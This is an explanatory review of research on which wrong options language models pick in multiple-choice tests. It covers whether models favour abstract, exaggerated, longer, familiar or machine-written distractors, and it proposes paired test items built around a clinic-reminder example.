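The task determines which options have partial support. The clinic manager, asked whether the reminders had helped, replied that the waiting room had needed more chairs. If the question is what the manager meant, "The waiting room had needed more chairs" is a tempting literal distractor, because it has the right form for an answer and the manager said it. If the question is what the manager said, it is the correct answer. If the question asks for the moral of the story, it is obviously not a moral, so models would probably ignore it, as they ignored the sentences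 copied from the fables.

A model's strength affects how many errors it makes more clearly than it affects their type. The choice model in the previous section helps to explain why. If $u_j$ is the score of option $j$, the error share of distractor $t$ within an item is:

$$\text{error share}_t = \frac{e^{u_t}}{\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} e^{u_j}}$$

This formula does not include the score of the correct answer, so a model that improves only by recognising the correct answer more reliably makes fewer errors but divides them among the distractors in the same proportions. Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o roughly fit this pattern on the fables. Their accuracy was 46.8% and 84.0%, but the partial-story moral accounted for 52% of Qwen's errors and 51% of GPT-4o's, and the feature-based moral for 32% and 31%.

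This agreement could be partly luck, because the formula applies to a single item and GPT-4o's remaining errors are on a harder selection of fables. The formula also can't describe the weakest models, which choose by position or at random. Models show a preference among distractors only once they can follow the text.

Finally, each test can show a preference only among the distractors its makers kept. The fable researchers removed the simplest surface options, and *EpiQAL* rewrote easy questions in its two harder sets to share less wording with the correct answers. The fable test also used different writers for different types of option, so machine writing may have affected which options the models chose.

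A study could separate these influences by having people and a language model each write a surface and a deep distractor for the same items, with a literal distractor as a separate type where the text allows it. Readers who had not seen the models' answers could then rate how much of the passage supports each option. If models of similar accuracy still chose the deep distractors more often when the writer and the degree of support were the same, depth would be the likely reason.

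## Whether models prefer abstract or exaggerated answers

The suspicion that models favour abstract or exaggerated options can be tested. If it is right, then with correctness, length and wording held equal, a model will pick the more general or stronger option more often than gaps in its knowledge would explain.

The part about knowledge is the hardest to test. A model that has lost track of how far missed appointments fell will sometimes pick an exaggerated figure by accident. If it has no preference, though, it should pick figures that are too small just as often. A tester can check this with two versions of the clinic passage, one in which missed appointments fall from 20% to 15% and one in which they fall from 20% to 10%. Both versions have the options "Missed appointments fell by a quarter" and "Missed appointments fell by a half". The bias towards the stronger claim is then:

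$$\text{bias} = P(\text{picks half} \mid \text{quarter is correct}) - P(\text{picks quarter} \mid \text{half is correct})$$

If a model wrongly picks "a half" 30% of the time and "a quarter" 10% of the time, its bias toward "a half" is 20 percentage points. A model that didn't know the answer but had no preference between the two would not show this bias.

Testing whether models prefer more general answers requires its own pairs of options that differ in generality, such as a trial at two clinics and a trial at every clinic in the city. It also requires separate results for vaguer options and sweeping ones.

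### Benchmarks that come close

Direct tests of this kind appear to be rare. Several benchmarks have suitable questions, but none isolates a preference for general or strong options.

Questions about the implied meaning of pictures are a natural way to test whether models prefer abstract or exaggerated answers, since it is easy to read too much into a cartoon. *II-Bench* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) has 1,434 six-option questions of this kind about comics, posters, paintings and other images. The distractors are based on nuances of the image's meaning, so some are probably too broad or too strong, but the test doesn't label them that way.

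Liu and colleagues sorted a sample of errors by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images. Misread metaphors accounted for 36%, misread details for 21% and surface-level interpretations for 15%. The misread metaphors could include both answers that exaggerated a cartoon's message and answers that got it completely wrong. They also report that models struggle with abstract images, but "abstract" there describes the pictures, not the answer options.

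Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *MMR-V*, wrote 1,257 questions about videos, with about ten options each. They compared three sources of distractors on 100 of the questions:

| Source of the distractors | GPT-4o's accuracy | Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's own wrong answers to the open question | 59% | 37% |
| Human writers | 62% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, after seeing the correct answer | 70% | 51% |

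GPT-4o's mistakes when answering the questions misled both models more than the wrong answers it wrote as distractors. (It answered only 17% of the questions correctly, and for those the researchers used other distractors.) These mistakes would be useful for studying exaggeration because nobody designed them to exaggerate. *MMR-V* doesn't label which ones do, but if readers labelled them and found most too sweeping or too strong, that would be evidence that GPT-4o tends to exaggerate when it is wrong.

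In *MMR-V*, models scored on average 7.9 percentage points higher on questions about hidden meanings, such as metaphors and themes, than on questions about visible details. People did better on visible details (91.2%) than on hidden meanings (80.6%). Zhu and colleagues' explanation for the models' result is that clues to a hidden meaning recur throughout a video, while a visible detail, such as a lighter in a magician's hand, may appear in only a few frames. A preference for abstract options would also raise models' scores on hidden meanings if the correct answers tend to be abstract, but that is a more complicated explanation.

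Pan and colleagues' instructions for writing distractors are closer to what a direct test needs. They list overgeneralisation as a type of distractor and require every option to resemble the correct answer in length, style and structure, typically at 20 to 60 words. Counting models' choices by type on such items would show whether sweeping options account for a disproportionate share of errors. The test would still need items in which the sweeping option is correct. In *EpiQAL*, models often chose options based on speculation or a study's limitations. This may also reflect overclaiming, but the category mixes too many kinds of error to tell.

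### Errors in both directions on a professional exam

Individual errors can illustrate a preference for one kind of wrong answer, but a few examples could easily suggest a preference whether or not it exists. Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, gave 993 practice questions to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2. Scrum is a method of organising software teams, and its official guide sets out strict rules. Average accuracy was as high as 97.5%, so Vilar and colleagues examined a few questions that all three models got wrong.

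One was a true-or-false statement that the Product Owner is "the main person responsible for engaging the stakeholders". The models accepted it, but the answer key marks it false because the guide gives that job to the whole team. The claim is exaggerated, and many people who work with Scrum would probably accept it too.

The models also accepted the statement that the Product Backlog, the team's list of future work, "might commit to a Product Goal". The answer key marks it false because the commitment is compulsory, so the error here is accepting a claim that is too weak. In ordinary logic this vaguer statement is even true, since whatever must happen also might happen.

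A third question asked for the two best times to refine items on the list. The models correctly chose "Throughout the Sprints" (a Sprint is a short, fixed period of work). But instead of "During Sprint Planning events", they chose refining items during the Sprint only "if they have not been refined in the previous Sprints", a restriction that is not in the guide.

Of the three model errors that Vilar and colleagues describe as overgeneralisation, one is too strong, one is too weak and one is too narrow. The cases are hand-picked and have no selection rates, and two come from true-or-false questions, where the model has no alternative to compare. They are therefore not evidence that models prefer either general or strong answers.

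### Reading meaning into gestures

The most relevant multiple-choice evidence comes from *Mind the Motions* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), a test of body language that uses annotated gestures in four-second clips from films, sitcoms and reality shows. Some gestures reveal a state of mind in context, while others, labelled "invalid", are easy to notice but point to no particular state. In the Explanation task, the model gets a clip, the surrounding dialogue and the name of a gesture, and chooses what the gesture means from four options.

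Choosing a psychological meaning for an invalid gesture counts as over-interpretation. Calling a meaningful gesture invalid counts as under-interpretation. Choosing the wrong meaning for a meaningful gesture is a separate kind of error. The table shows accuracy on the two kinds of gesture:

| | Meaningful gestures | Invalid gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 76.3% | 86.3% |
| Other people | 63.3% | 73.3% |
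| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.2% | 63.5% |
| o1 | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.9% | 49.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 65.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.1% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.3% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 66.0% | 29.5% |
| InternVL3 2B | 51.3% | 6.5% |

Most of the models matched the non-psychologists on meaningful gestures, so nearly all of the gap comes from the invalid ones. In one case, o1 interpreted a person sitting forward as intending to be empathetic. Lee and colleagues report that over-interpretation was far more common than under-interpretation, even though most of the gestures were meaningful and so offered more chances for under-interpretation.

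The smallest models did worst, but size helped only up to a point. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model did far better on invalid gestures than its 3-billion-parameter model, but its 32-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion one. (Parameters are the numbers set during training.) Gemini 1.5 Flash was almost as accurate on invalid gestures as on meaningful ones, so even these older models don't all show the tendency.

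The comparison between models and people is not entirely fair. Judging from the published totals, invalid gestures made up about a sixth of the models' questions but at least half of the people's. People who see many meaningless gestures may become more likely to answer that a gesture means nothing.

The results could also come from models avoiding the answer "invalid". It works like "none of the above", which models often avoided in the fable test. The smallest Qwen got none of the invalid gestures right, when guessing among four options would give about 25%, so it seems to have avoided "invalid" altogether. A model that does this will over-interpret every invalid gesture, even if it has no preference for strong claims.

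A better item would give the modest answer the same form as the others. For the person sitting forward, the options could include "He is getting comfortable in his chair" and "He wants to show empathy". If models still preferred the empathy answer, the reason could not be that they avoid choosing "invalid".

*Mind the Motions* offers only limited evidence on whether models prefer exaggerated answers. It shows that models choose a meaning for a gesture when the evidence supports none, but it doesn't compare milder with more extreme meanings or test whether models prefer abstract answers. Because each question has a single answer from a list, its method applies to other multiple-choice tests better than that of any other evidence for the preference.

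### When models can tick several boxes

*MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same two terms to newer models. Its questions are about what motivates characters as a picture story unfolds. In one story, a woman, Debbie, sits alone at a formal dinner and reaches for her phone, which suggests curiosity. A later picture shows a group photograph on the screen, so the best explanation becomes that she misses her family.

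Grok-4.1-Fast and Gemini-3-Flash over-interpreted nearly three times as often as they under-interpreted. Nemotron-Nano-12B, a smaller model, made more than 31,000 over-interpretations and about 7,000 under-interpretations. Chung and colleagues suggest that the models keep relying on earlier clues after the story has moved on.

These figures depend on the format, because a question can have several correct answers and the model can select as many as it likes. Every wrong option selected is a false positive (FP), which counts as over-interpretation, and every correct option missed is a false negative (FN), which counts as under-interpretation. The difference between the two counts is therefore fixed by how many options the model selects:

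$$\text{FP} - \text{FN} = \text{options selected} - \text{options that are correct}$$

Nemotron's surplus of about 24,000 over 16,092 questions is roughly one and a half extra options per question. In an ordinary test with one correct answer, every error consists of one wrong option selected and one correct option missed, so the two counts are equal and a ratio of three to one could not occur. The ratio shows that models select too many options, which is a form of overclaiming in extent, but it doesn't show which option they would pick if they could have only one.

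The same caution applies to *Evaluating 21st-Century Competencies in Postsecondary Curricula with Large Language Models* (2026), in which models labelled the skills that course documents teach. Over-interpretation occurred with every model and every type of document. When a document mentioned an exam, models tended to infer that students would have to write and credited the course with teaching writing, while human annotators wanted clearer evidence. The task did not involve choosing between rival answers, but most exams probably do involve some writing, and a plausible inference of this kind could make an overclaiming option attractive.

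### Inferences that go too far

A listener can miss a hint or find one that isn't there, and training that fixes one error may not fix the other. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare what a speaker said with what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else. The models generated their own practice questions and graded their own answers. On items from the collection that includes Nate and the garbage bag, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 81.7% to 85.8%, close to the human figure of 86.4%.

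Park and colleagues then had GPT-4.1-mini sort the errors into five types, allowing more than one type per error. After training, missed intentions fell from 40 to 22 and literal readings from 30 to 15. Errors labeled "unsupported or overextended inference" did not decrease. Since the models made fewer errors overall, these made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

So getting past the literal meaning and avoiding over-interpretation seem to be separate skills. Cao and colleagues saw something similar when a question about the speaker's intentions moved some errors from literal options to other wrong ones.

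The labels seem reasonably reliable, since three people who labelled 40 errors without seeing GPT-4.1-mini's labels agreed with it about 83% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. But the labels describe how the model failed, not the option it chose, and a model could make an overextended inference and choose an option that is neither extreme nor general. The study therefore doesn't measure how general or strong the answers are, though labelling the options of the same items would be a small addition.

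### Summaries that generalise too much

The strongest evidence about sweeping claims comes from free writing. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. Even when prompted to be accurate, most of the models drew broader conclusions than the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for models as for human writers (odds ratio 4.85, 95% CI 3.06 to 7.70). Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

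This bears directly on generality in the sense of sweeping claims. A model that read the clinic passage and wrote "Text reminders reduce missed appointments" would be making this error. Some of the generalised conclusions also concern strength. When a text reports a result and its summary recommends a treatment, the two differ in more than the number of cases they cover.

Whether the same models would choose a sweeping option from a list is much less certain. A summary has to be short, so limits such as "at two clinics over three months" are easy to drop, and the model has no narrower version to compare it with. A multiple-choice item includes both the restricted conclusion and the generalised one, and comparing them may reveal the difference. The fable test gives some reason to expect this, since comparing the morals helped even a strong model reject the wrong ones.

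Peters and Chin-Yee's material could settle the question. A tester could take a generalised sentence from a model's own summary, write a restricted version of the same length, and ask the model which one the source supports. If the model chose its own sentence, that would show that its preference carries over from writing to choosing.

### When a specific answer beats a general one

Two studies of how models complete sentences seem to contradict the idea that models like general answers. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Can Language Models Be Specific?*, used sentences with a missing word, such as "Toronto is located in ___". Both "Ontario" and "Canada" are true, but "Ontario" is more specific. For each type of fact $r$, they measured how often a model gave the specific word $y_1$ a higher probability than the general word $y_2$:

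$$p_r = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which } P(y_1) > P(y_2)}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

Over more than 20,000 pairs, five early models (versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa) preferred the specific word 57% to 63% of the time on average. A model with no preference would score 50%. The models' scores were 58% to 81% for categories, such as whether a tracking ship is a "vessel" or a "vehicle", but only 42% to 50% for the locations of places.

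Because both words are true, the test rules out ignorance of the correct answer as a reason for a model to pick the broad one. It doesn't rule out word frequency. In 95% of the location pairs, the specific name was the rarer word in Wikipedia. When Huang and colleagues hid the subject, leaving only a statement that something was located somewhere, the models preferred the specific name in just 4% to 23% of location pairs. Naming Toronto as the subject, for example, must therefore have pushed them strongly towards "Ontario", against a starting preference for common names.

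General terms are often common, so any test of abstraction can confound generality with word frequency. A model that seems to prefer "vehicle" for its generality may only be favoring a frequent word. The effect of frequency should be larger when a tester scores the text of each option than when the model chooses a letter.

*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) made the choice harder by setting a correct general answer against a wrong specific one. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a cooperative speaker gives as much information as is needed but asserts only what they know. Someone who doesn't know where Allan Peiper was born can still say that he is Australian, or that he is a cyclist.

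They tested Pythia, a family of research models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters whose training text is public. This let them check that the models had probably seen the real names in the test and had rarely, if ever, seen the invented ones. For the sentence about Peiper's birthplace, the specific completion is "Victoria" and the general ones include "his hometown" and "a region in his country". They compared completions by surprisal:

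$$\text{surprisal}(y) = -\log P(y)$$

A lower surprisal means the model assigns the completion a higher probability. The smaller models preferred the correct general completions, while the larger ones preferred the wrong specific ones. This held for both real and invented names, and the preference for specific completions grew when the prompt included more background.

Two of the models also mostly named something specific when they wrote their own completions, even for invented people and companies about which no specific answer could be correct. A simple classifier could generally tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones using the internal activity of models with more than 2 billion parameters, with a score above 0.9, where guessing gives 0.5. A failure to distinguish unfamiliar names therefore does not fully explain the larger models' preference for specific answers.

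These results count against a preference for vaguer options, at least in larger models, but some of the general completions were strange. Hardly anyone writes that a man "was born in his hometown", and "was born in the country" usually means that he grew up outside a city. Large models predict ordinary writing well, so they would give such phrases a low probability whether or not they preferred specific answers. Srinivas and colleagues similarly suggest that small models chose general phrases because those phrases consist of frequent words.

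Neither study showed the models a question with a list of options. This matters because Bondielli and colleagues found that measuring the likelihood of a statement on its own gives different results from asking a model to choose in a prompt. The Pythia models also had not been trained to answer questions. A current chatbot might well choose "a region in his country" if the alternative were a town it had no evidence for.

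### Sweeping and specific claims both say more

Models generalise in summaries and give specifics in sentence completion, but in both cases they favour a statement that implies a more cautious alternative and is therefore less likely to be true. The general claim "Reminders work at every clinic" implies that they worked at these two, and the specific claim "Peiper was born in Victoria" implies that he was born in a region of his country.

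The gestures also fit this pattern, because "he wants to show empathy" is more informative than "the gesture means nothing in particular". On this description, models would tend to choose informative claims that go beyond the evidence, so they would favour sweeping options and avoid vaguer ones.

A general preference for stronger claims does not so easily explain the literal errors in *VakyArth* and in Cao and colleagues' test. A model that takes a hint literally has inferred too little, and the statement that the Product Backlog "might" commit to a goal is also too weak. Something else would have to override the preference in these cases, perhaps a tendency to stick to the exact words on the page.

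The paired clinic passages could separate these possibilities. A model that favours informative claims should be biased towards "a half" and "every clinic" and against "Attendance changed somewhere". A model that simply favours broad, familiar language should be biased towards the vague statement too.

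## Why a model might choose a broader or stronger option

Even if the paired clinic passages show that a model picks "every clinic" more often than gaps in its knowledge would explain, the breadth of the claim may not be the reason. The model might pick the option because it is longer than the others, sounds more familiar or is harder to disprove.

Experiments show that an option's length affects how often models pick it, and that models often pick an option only because the others look worse. The evidence on familiarity is mixed, and the evidence on style comes from a different task. None of these experiments varied how general or strong the options were, so every explanation below is conjecture when applied to abstract or exaggerated options.

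### Longer options

A model may simply favour longer options. In a carelessly written exam, the correct answer can be the longest because the writer had to qualify it. A model that has read many exams could learn to treat length as a clue.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, had GPT-4o write a longer version of each option in MMLU without adding hints about the answer. (This is another version of *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length*, so the two titles are one piece of evidence.) "Paris", for example, became "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". They then swapped some of the long versions into the original questions:

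| Model | Original | Correct option longer | One wrong option longer | All wrong options longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.3% | 89.0% | 36.3% | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 85.6% | 53.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8% | 93.6% | 70.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 89.7% | 83.3% | 85.6% |

Compared with the original questions, a longer correct option raised Qwen's score by 29 points and a longer wrong option lowered it by 24. The effects were much smaller for GPT-4o. The drop from 89 to 36 in the study's abstract is the difference between Qwen's scores on these two altered versions of the test.

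The last column fits the earlier suggestion that models may also favour the option whose length stands out. If models only preferred longer options, lengthening all three wrong options should lower the score more than lengthening one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the choice model would predict a score of about 39% if every question were equally hard, but the actual score was 64.8%, almost the same as on the original questions. A preference for the option whose length stands out, here the short correct answer, may have offset a preference for long options.

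The long versions also contain more detail, so the results can't separate a preference for length from a preference for detail.

Length would often work against sweeping options, because they drop the limits that make a careful finding long. A tester can check by adding a definition that lengthens an option without changing its claim:

- Missed appointments, meaning appointments that patients did not attend, fell at the two clinics.
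- Missed appointments, meaning appointments that patients did not attend, fall at every clinic that sends reminders.

One version of the item adds the definition only to the correct answer, and another adds it only to the sweeping option. If length is the cause, the model's choices will shift towards whichever option has the definition. If breadth is the cause, the sweeping option will draw more than an equal share of the errors in both versions.

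### Elaborate options

Developers often use language models as judges to compare two answers and pick the better one. A model that favors elaborate writing as a judge might also favor it when answering multiple-choice questions. It could then choose an exaggerated option because that option sounds thorough or expert.

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, built a program that searches for judges' biases. A larger model rewrites the wrong answer in each pair to add a quality that might sway the judge, such as extra detail. The judge picks an answer and explains why, and the larger model uses the explanations of the judge's mistakes to propose further biases. The program then tests each proposed bias on 620 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. It keeps a bias if rewriting the wrong answers to fit it raises the judge's error rate.

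The list for Qwen2.5-7B included preferences for complex answers where a simple one would do and for rich and complete answers. But a bias was listed if errors increased at all. For Qwen3-8B, "moral licensing" was listed because the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs. "Elaboration bias" has much better support, with a rise to 46.8%. The lists from different runs also include both a novelty bias and a familiarity bias, so together the labels could explain almost any mistake.

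Much of the effect may come from length. On a second set of pairs, the rewritten answers raised the error rate of a Llama model from 24.9% to 46.4% and that of a Mistral model from 34.7% to 54.7%. When the researchers shortened the rewritten answers to about their original length, the rates fell to 27.9% and 36.1%. Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the main cause, but shortening the answers removed about nine-tenths of the added errors. It may also have removed some of the persuasive content, so the experiment doesn't establish whether length is the main cause.

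A harder test built from the same pairs suggests that content matters too. Its wrong answers were on average only 8.4% longer than the originals, yet GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% to 74.7%. The test contains only rewrites that had already fooled another model, so a typical rewrite would raise the error rate less.

The preference may come partly from training. Developers commonly train models on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and that answer may often be the more elaborate one. When Lai and colleagues trained the Mistral model on a standard set of such pairs, its error rate as a judge rose from 14.3% to 20.6%. When they used a version of the set in which the worse answers had the persuasive qualities, the error rate was 13.3%.

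All of this concerns long answers in pairs. To see whether style matters for short options, a tester could write the same sweeping claim in two ways, each nine words long:

- **Plain:** Text reminders mean fewer missed appointments at every clinic.
- **Technical:** SMS-based reminder interventions reduce patient non-attendance at every clinic.

If a plain and a technical version of the same option appear in turn in the same item, a model that favours elaborate style should pick the technical version more often, while one that favours breadth should pick both equally often.

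### Familiar options

Some names and claims appear far more often than others in a model's training data, and the model may choose an option because it is familiar, even if it is wrong. A sentence like "Reminders reduce missed appointments" appears in many texts, while a result from two particular clinics may appear in only one.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with names and other short factual answers. Its benchmark, PopMCQ, keeps each question and its correct answer fixed while changing the distractors, and measures popularity by Wikipedia page views. All three distractors are more popular than the correct answer in the "popular trap" version and less popular in the reverse version.

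The study's main result, that models chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time in the trap, comes from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which answered 31.1% of the questions correctly. Every wrong option in the trap is more popular than the correct one, so any model with that score would choose a more popular wrong answer 69% of the time, whatever its preferences. This also explains the strong negative correlation between correctness and popularity in the trap.

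Comparing accuracy across versions is more informative:

| Model | Random distractors | Popular trap | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

The trap did not hurt the four open models, and Gemma did better with it. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some very famous names are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. Claude and Gemini lost six to seven points, which suggests that familiarity misled them. However, the study also reports that in the trap Claude was right 58.7% of the time and chose an option from the more popular half of the list 50.5% of the time. The correct answer is never in that half, so the two figures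 cannot total more than 100%, and at least one of them must be wrong.

Another version of the questions allows a cleaner comparison among wrong options. The correct answer is "None of the above", and the distractors are one very popular name and two obscure ones. Models chose the popular name 34% of the time and the correct answer 11% of the time, which leaves about 55% for the two obscure names. The popular name therefore accounted for 38% of the errors, compared with 33% by chance, which is a modest preference for the familiar option.

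Abdallah and colleagues also tested whether models chose popular distractors despite knowing the answer. Five models first answered without seeing any options. On the questions they got right, their accuracy in the trap was only 52%. The options clearly led to errors, but the cause could be the distractors' plausibility or the format itself. About 29% of all errors in the trap were on questions that the same model got right in the reverse version. This is weak evidence that the models knew the answers, because a model guessing among four options would get 25% of the reverse questions right.

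The study's correction, PopDebias, reduces the probability of each option according to its popularity:

$$q_i \propto p_i \left(1 - b\,\frac{\text{Pop}_i}{\max_j \text{Pop}_j}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's original probability for option $i$, $\text{Pop}_i$ is the option's popularity from 0 to 1, and $b$ is the estimated strength of the bias. The method estimates $b$ from a small set of questions with known answers. In one question, DeepSeek gave a probability of 0.276 to Marguerite of Valois (popularity 1.00), but the correct answer was Marie de' Medici (popularity 0.356). If $b$ were 0.5, Marguerite's weight would fall to 0.138, and Marie would rank above her if Marie's original probability was above 0.168.

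PopDebias raised accuracy in the trap by an average of 27.6 percentage points across eight models. But a program that always chose the least popular option would score 100% there. Falcon-7B went from 26.5%, about what guessing would give, to 76.2%. A model at chance level is unlikely to have known the answers, so the correction probably used popularity as a clue. In the reverse version, where that clue is absent, the average gain was 2.2 points.

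Page views measure how famous a name is, and nobody has shown that well-known generalisations affect models' choices in the same way. A tester could reverse the clinic result so that missed appointments rise after the reminders begin. The option "Missed appointments rise at every clinic that sends reminders" would then be as broad as the original but much less familiar. A model that favours broad claims should pick it as often as the original, while a model that relies on claims familiar from its training data should pick it less often.

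### Common words and common topics

A related explanation is that models favour common words. General words are often common, as with the place names in Huang and colleagues' test, so favouring common words could look like a preference for abstract options.

Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) found in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* that correct answers tend to be more prevalent in Wikipedia than distractors. They measured how much text is about each option, not how often its words appear. For each question, they used embeddings to find the five passages closest to all the options together and assigned each passage to the option it most resembled. An option with three of the five passages has a prevalence of 60%.

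Always choosing the most prevalent option, without reading the question, beat random guessing by 0.9 to 9.0 percentage points on four sets of exam questions written by people. When Qwen models wrote new distractors, the advantage reached 14 points. With distractors from Gemma 4 or GPT-OSS, the strategy did about as well as guessing or somewhat worse. Correct answers were not consistently more prevalent in a broader collection of text that included news and forum posts.

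Zotos and colleagues' result shows that a model could gain a few points by preferring prevalent topics, though they did not test which options models choose. Such a preference would be hard to notice in ordinary scores. It would cause errors only on items where the most prevalent option is wrong, which may well be the case when a distractor is abstract. Prevalence also differs from familiarity to people. When 106 participants guessed which option most people would recognise, they tended, if anything, to choose the less prevalent ones.

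Some evidence from free writing suggests that models fall back on common, vague language. In *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, models described interactions between children and adults with phrases like "playing with toys". The open models' descriptions included less than 30% of the details in the human ones, even for clips where the same model had answered the multiple-choice questions correctly. Additional training on 485 clips raised one Qwen model's share from 11% to 23%. However, a model that writes vaguely may not choose a vague option when a specific one is next to it.

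The plain and technical versions of the sweeping option would also test this explanation. A model that favours common words should pick the plain version, while one that favours elaborate style should pick the technical one. To separate a preference for common words from a preference for breadth, the tester could word the correct answer as "Missed appointments fell at the two clinics" in one version of the question and "Missed appointments diminished at the two clinics" in another. If the rarer word makes the model switch to the sweeping option, word frequency is affecting its choice.

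### Who wrote the option

Language models tend to overgeneralise when they summarise research, so they may also write broader distractors than people do. If models also favour machine-written text, an apparent preference for broad options could really be a preference for machine-written ones.

In *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, each machine-written distractor drew about 1.8 times as many errors as the expert-written one. The comparison covers 7,645 errors that seventeen models made on 896 questions about what happened next in a clip, such as how a child responded to an adult. Experts wrote one distractor per question, describing a reaction that would fit the clip but did not happen. A Qwen model wrote the other two after seeing five frames of the clip, the correct answer and other notes written by people.

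The Qwen model's distractors may have matched the form of the correct answer more closely or been more plausible. Qwen models made 21.0% of their errors on the human-written distractor, close to the 22.9% for other models, so there is no sign that Qwen models could recognise and avoid distractors from their own family.

In *MMR-V*, the test about videos, GPT-4o's deliberately written distractors instead misled models less than the human-written ones did. Who writes the distractors clearly can matter, but neither people nor models always write the more tempting ones.

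For the clinic item, a person and a model should each write two distractors, one sweeping and one limited to the two clinics, such as "Missed payments fell at the two clinics". Both machine-written options will draw extra errors if authorship is the cause, while both sweeping options will if the cause is breadth.

### The least wrong option

A multiple-choice question asks for the best option on the list, so a model can answer correctly without believing that the other options are wrong. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, tested how often this happens. (MCQA stands for multiple-choice question answering.)

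The researchers began with questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, then asked it about each option separately. On the MMLU questions, GPT-4o accepted 95% of the correct answers and 27% of the wrong ones, while Llama 3 70B accepted 97% and 58%. When "None of the above" replaced the correct answer, GPT-4o chose that option 60% of the time and Llama 3 70B 23%.

Wang and colleagues also looked at questions the models had got wrong. When allowed to select several options, the models included the correct answer 79–94% of the time, usually together with the wrong option they had first chosen. When meaningless text replaced that wrong option, the models chose the correct answer 31–58% of the time. Guessing among the three remaining options would give 33%, so some models had little idea of the answer, while others had probably ranked it second.

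Some of this may reflect a tendency to agree with any statement, as in the fable test. Still, these results make it fairly clear that older models often chose by comparing the options, and that choosing one did not mean they had rejected the others.

How this could favour vague options is easy to see. Suppose a model goes through the options looking for mistakes, and has a probability $q$ of wrongly objecting to any one correct detail. If it judges the details independently, a true option with $k$ details survives with probability:

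$$P(\text{survives}) = (1 - q)^k$$

Suppose a model wrongly rejects each true detail with probability $q = 0.1$, independently of the others, and rejects an option if it rejects any detail in it. The model would accept "Attendance changed somewhere", which has one detail, 90% of the time. It would accept "Over three months, missed appointments fell from 20% to 15% at two city clinics", which has at least five, at most about 59% of the time, even though both statements are true.

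Models may choose sweeping options for a different reason. The clinic passage contradicts the exaggerated option but only fails to support the sweeping one, so to reject the sweeping one a model has to detect that support is missing. This explanation would fit the results of *EpiQAL*, where models made many errors by choosing options based on speculation or a study's limitations, but *EpiQAL* did not test it.

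Exam technique might add to the effect. Zotos and colleagues mention an "umbrella term" strategy, in which students choose the option that covers all the others they believe to be correct. Models may have learned this strategy from exam advice, though there is no direct evidence of it.

Adding true details to the correct answer would distinguish a model that prefers long options from one that rejects options by looking for mistakes. A model that prefers length should choose the correct answer more often as details are added, while one that looks for mistakes should choose it less often and move to options with less to check. A model that looks for mistakes should also choose the sweeping option more often than an exaggerated option that the passage contradicts.

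### When a model makes its choice

These explanations would act at different points as a model answers a question. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) propose in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that models first choose an option by its content and only later work out which letter to give. They studied Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B on school science questions and a simple task about colours.

They used *probes*, which are simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. The probes found this sequence:

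1. At the line break after each option, the activity indicates whether the model will select that option.
2. After the last option, it indicates which position on the list holds the winner.
3. Close to the point where the model answers, it indicates the winner's letter.

To separate content from letters, the researchers shuffled the letters but left the options in place. After the last option, the probes could still decode the winning option's position but not its new letter. Close to the answer, the reverse was true.

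Reading information from a model does not prove that the model uses it. Wong and colleagues therefore copied the part of the activity that the probes read from a run with one answer into a run with another. They measured how far this restored the first run's answer:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's score for the letter chosen in the first run. The "clean" run is the first one, the "corrupt" run is the altered one, and the "patched" run is the altered one with the copied activity. A value of 0 means copying had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the score. Copying the winner signal had almost no effect just after the last option but a large effect at the last token before the answer. The early signal may therefore be only a trace of the decision, or the model may use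 it in a form that the probes missed.

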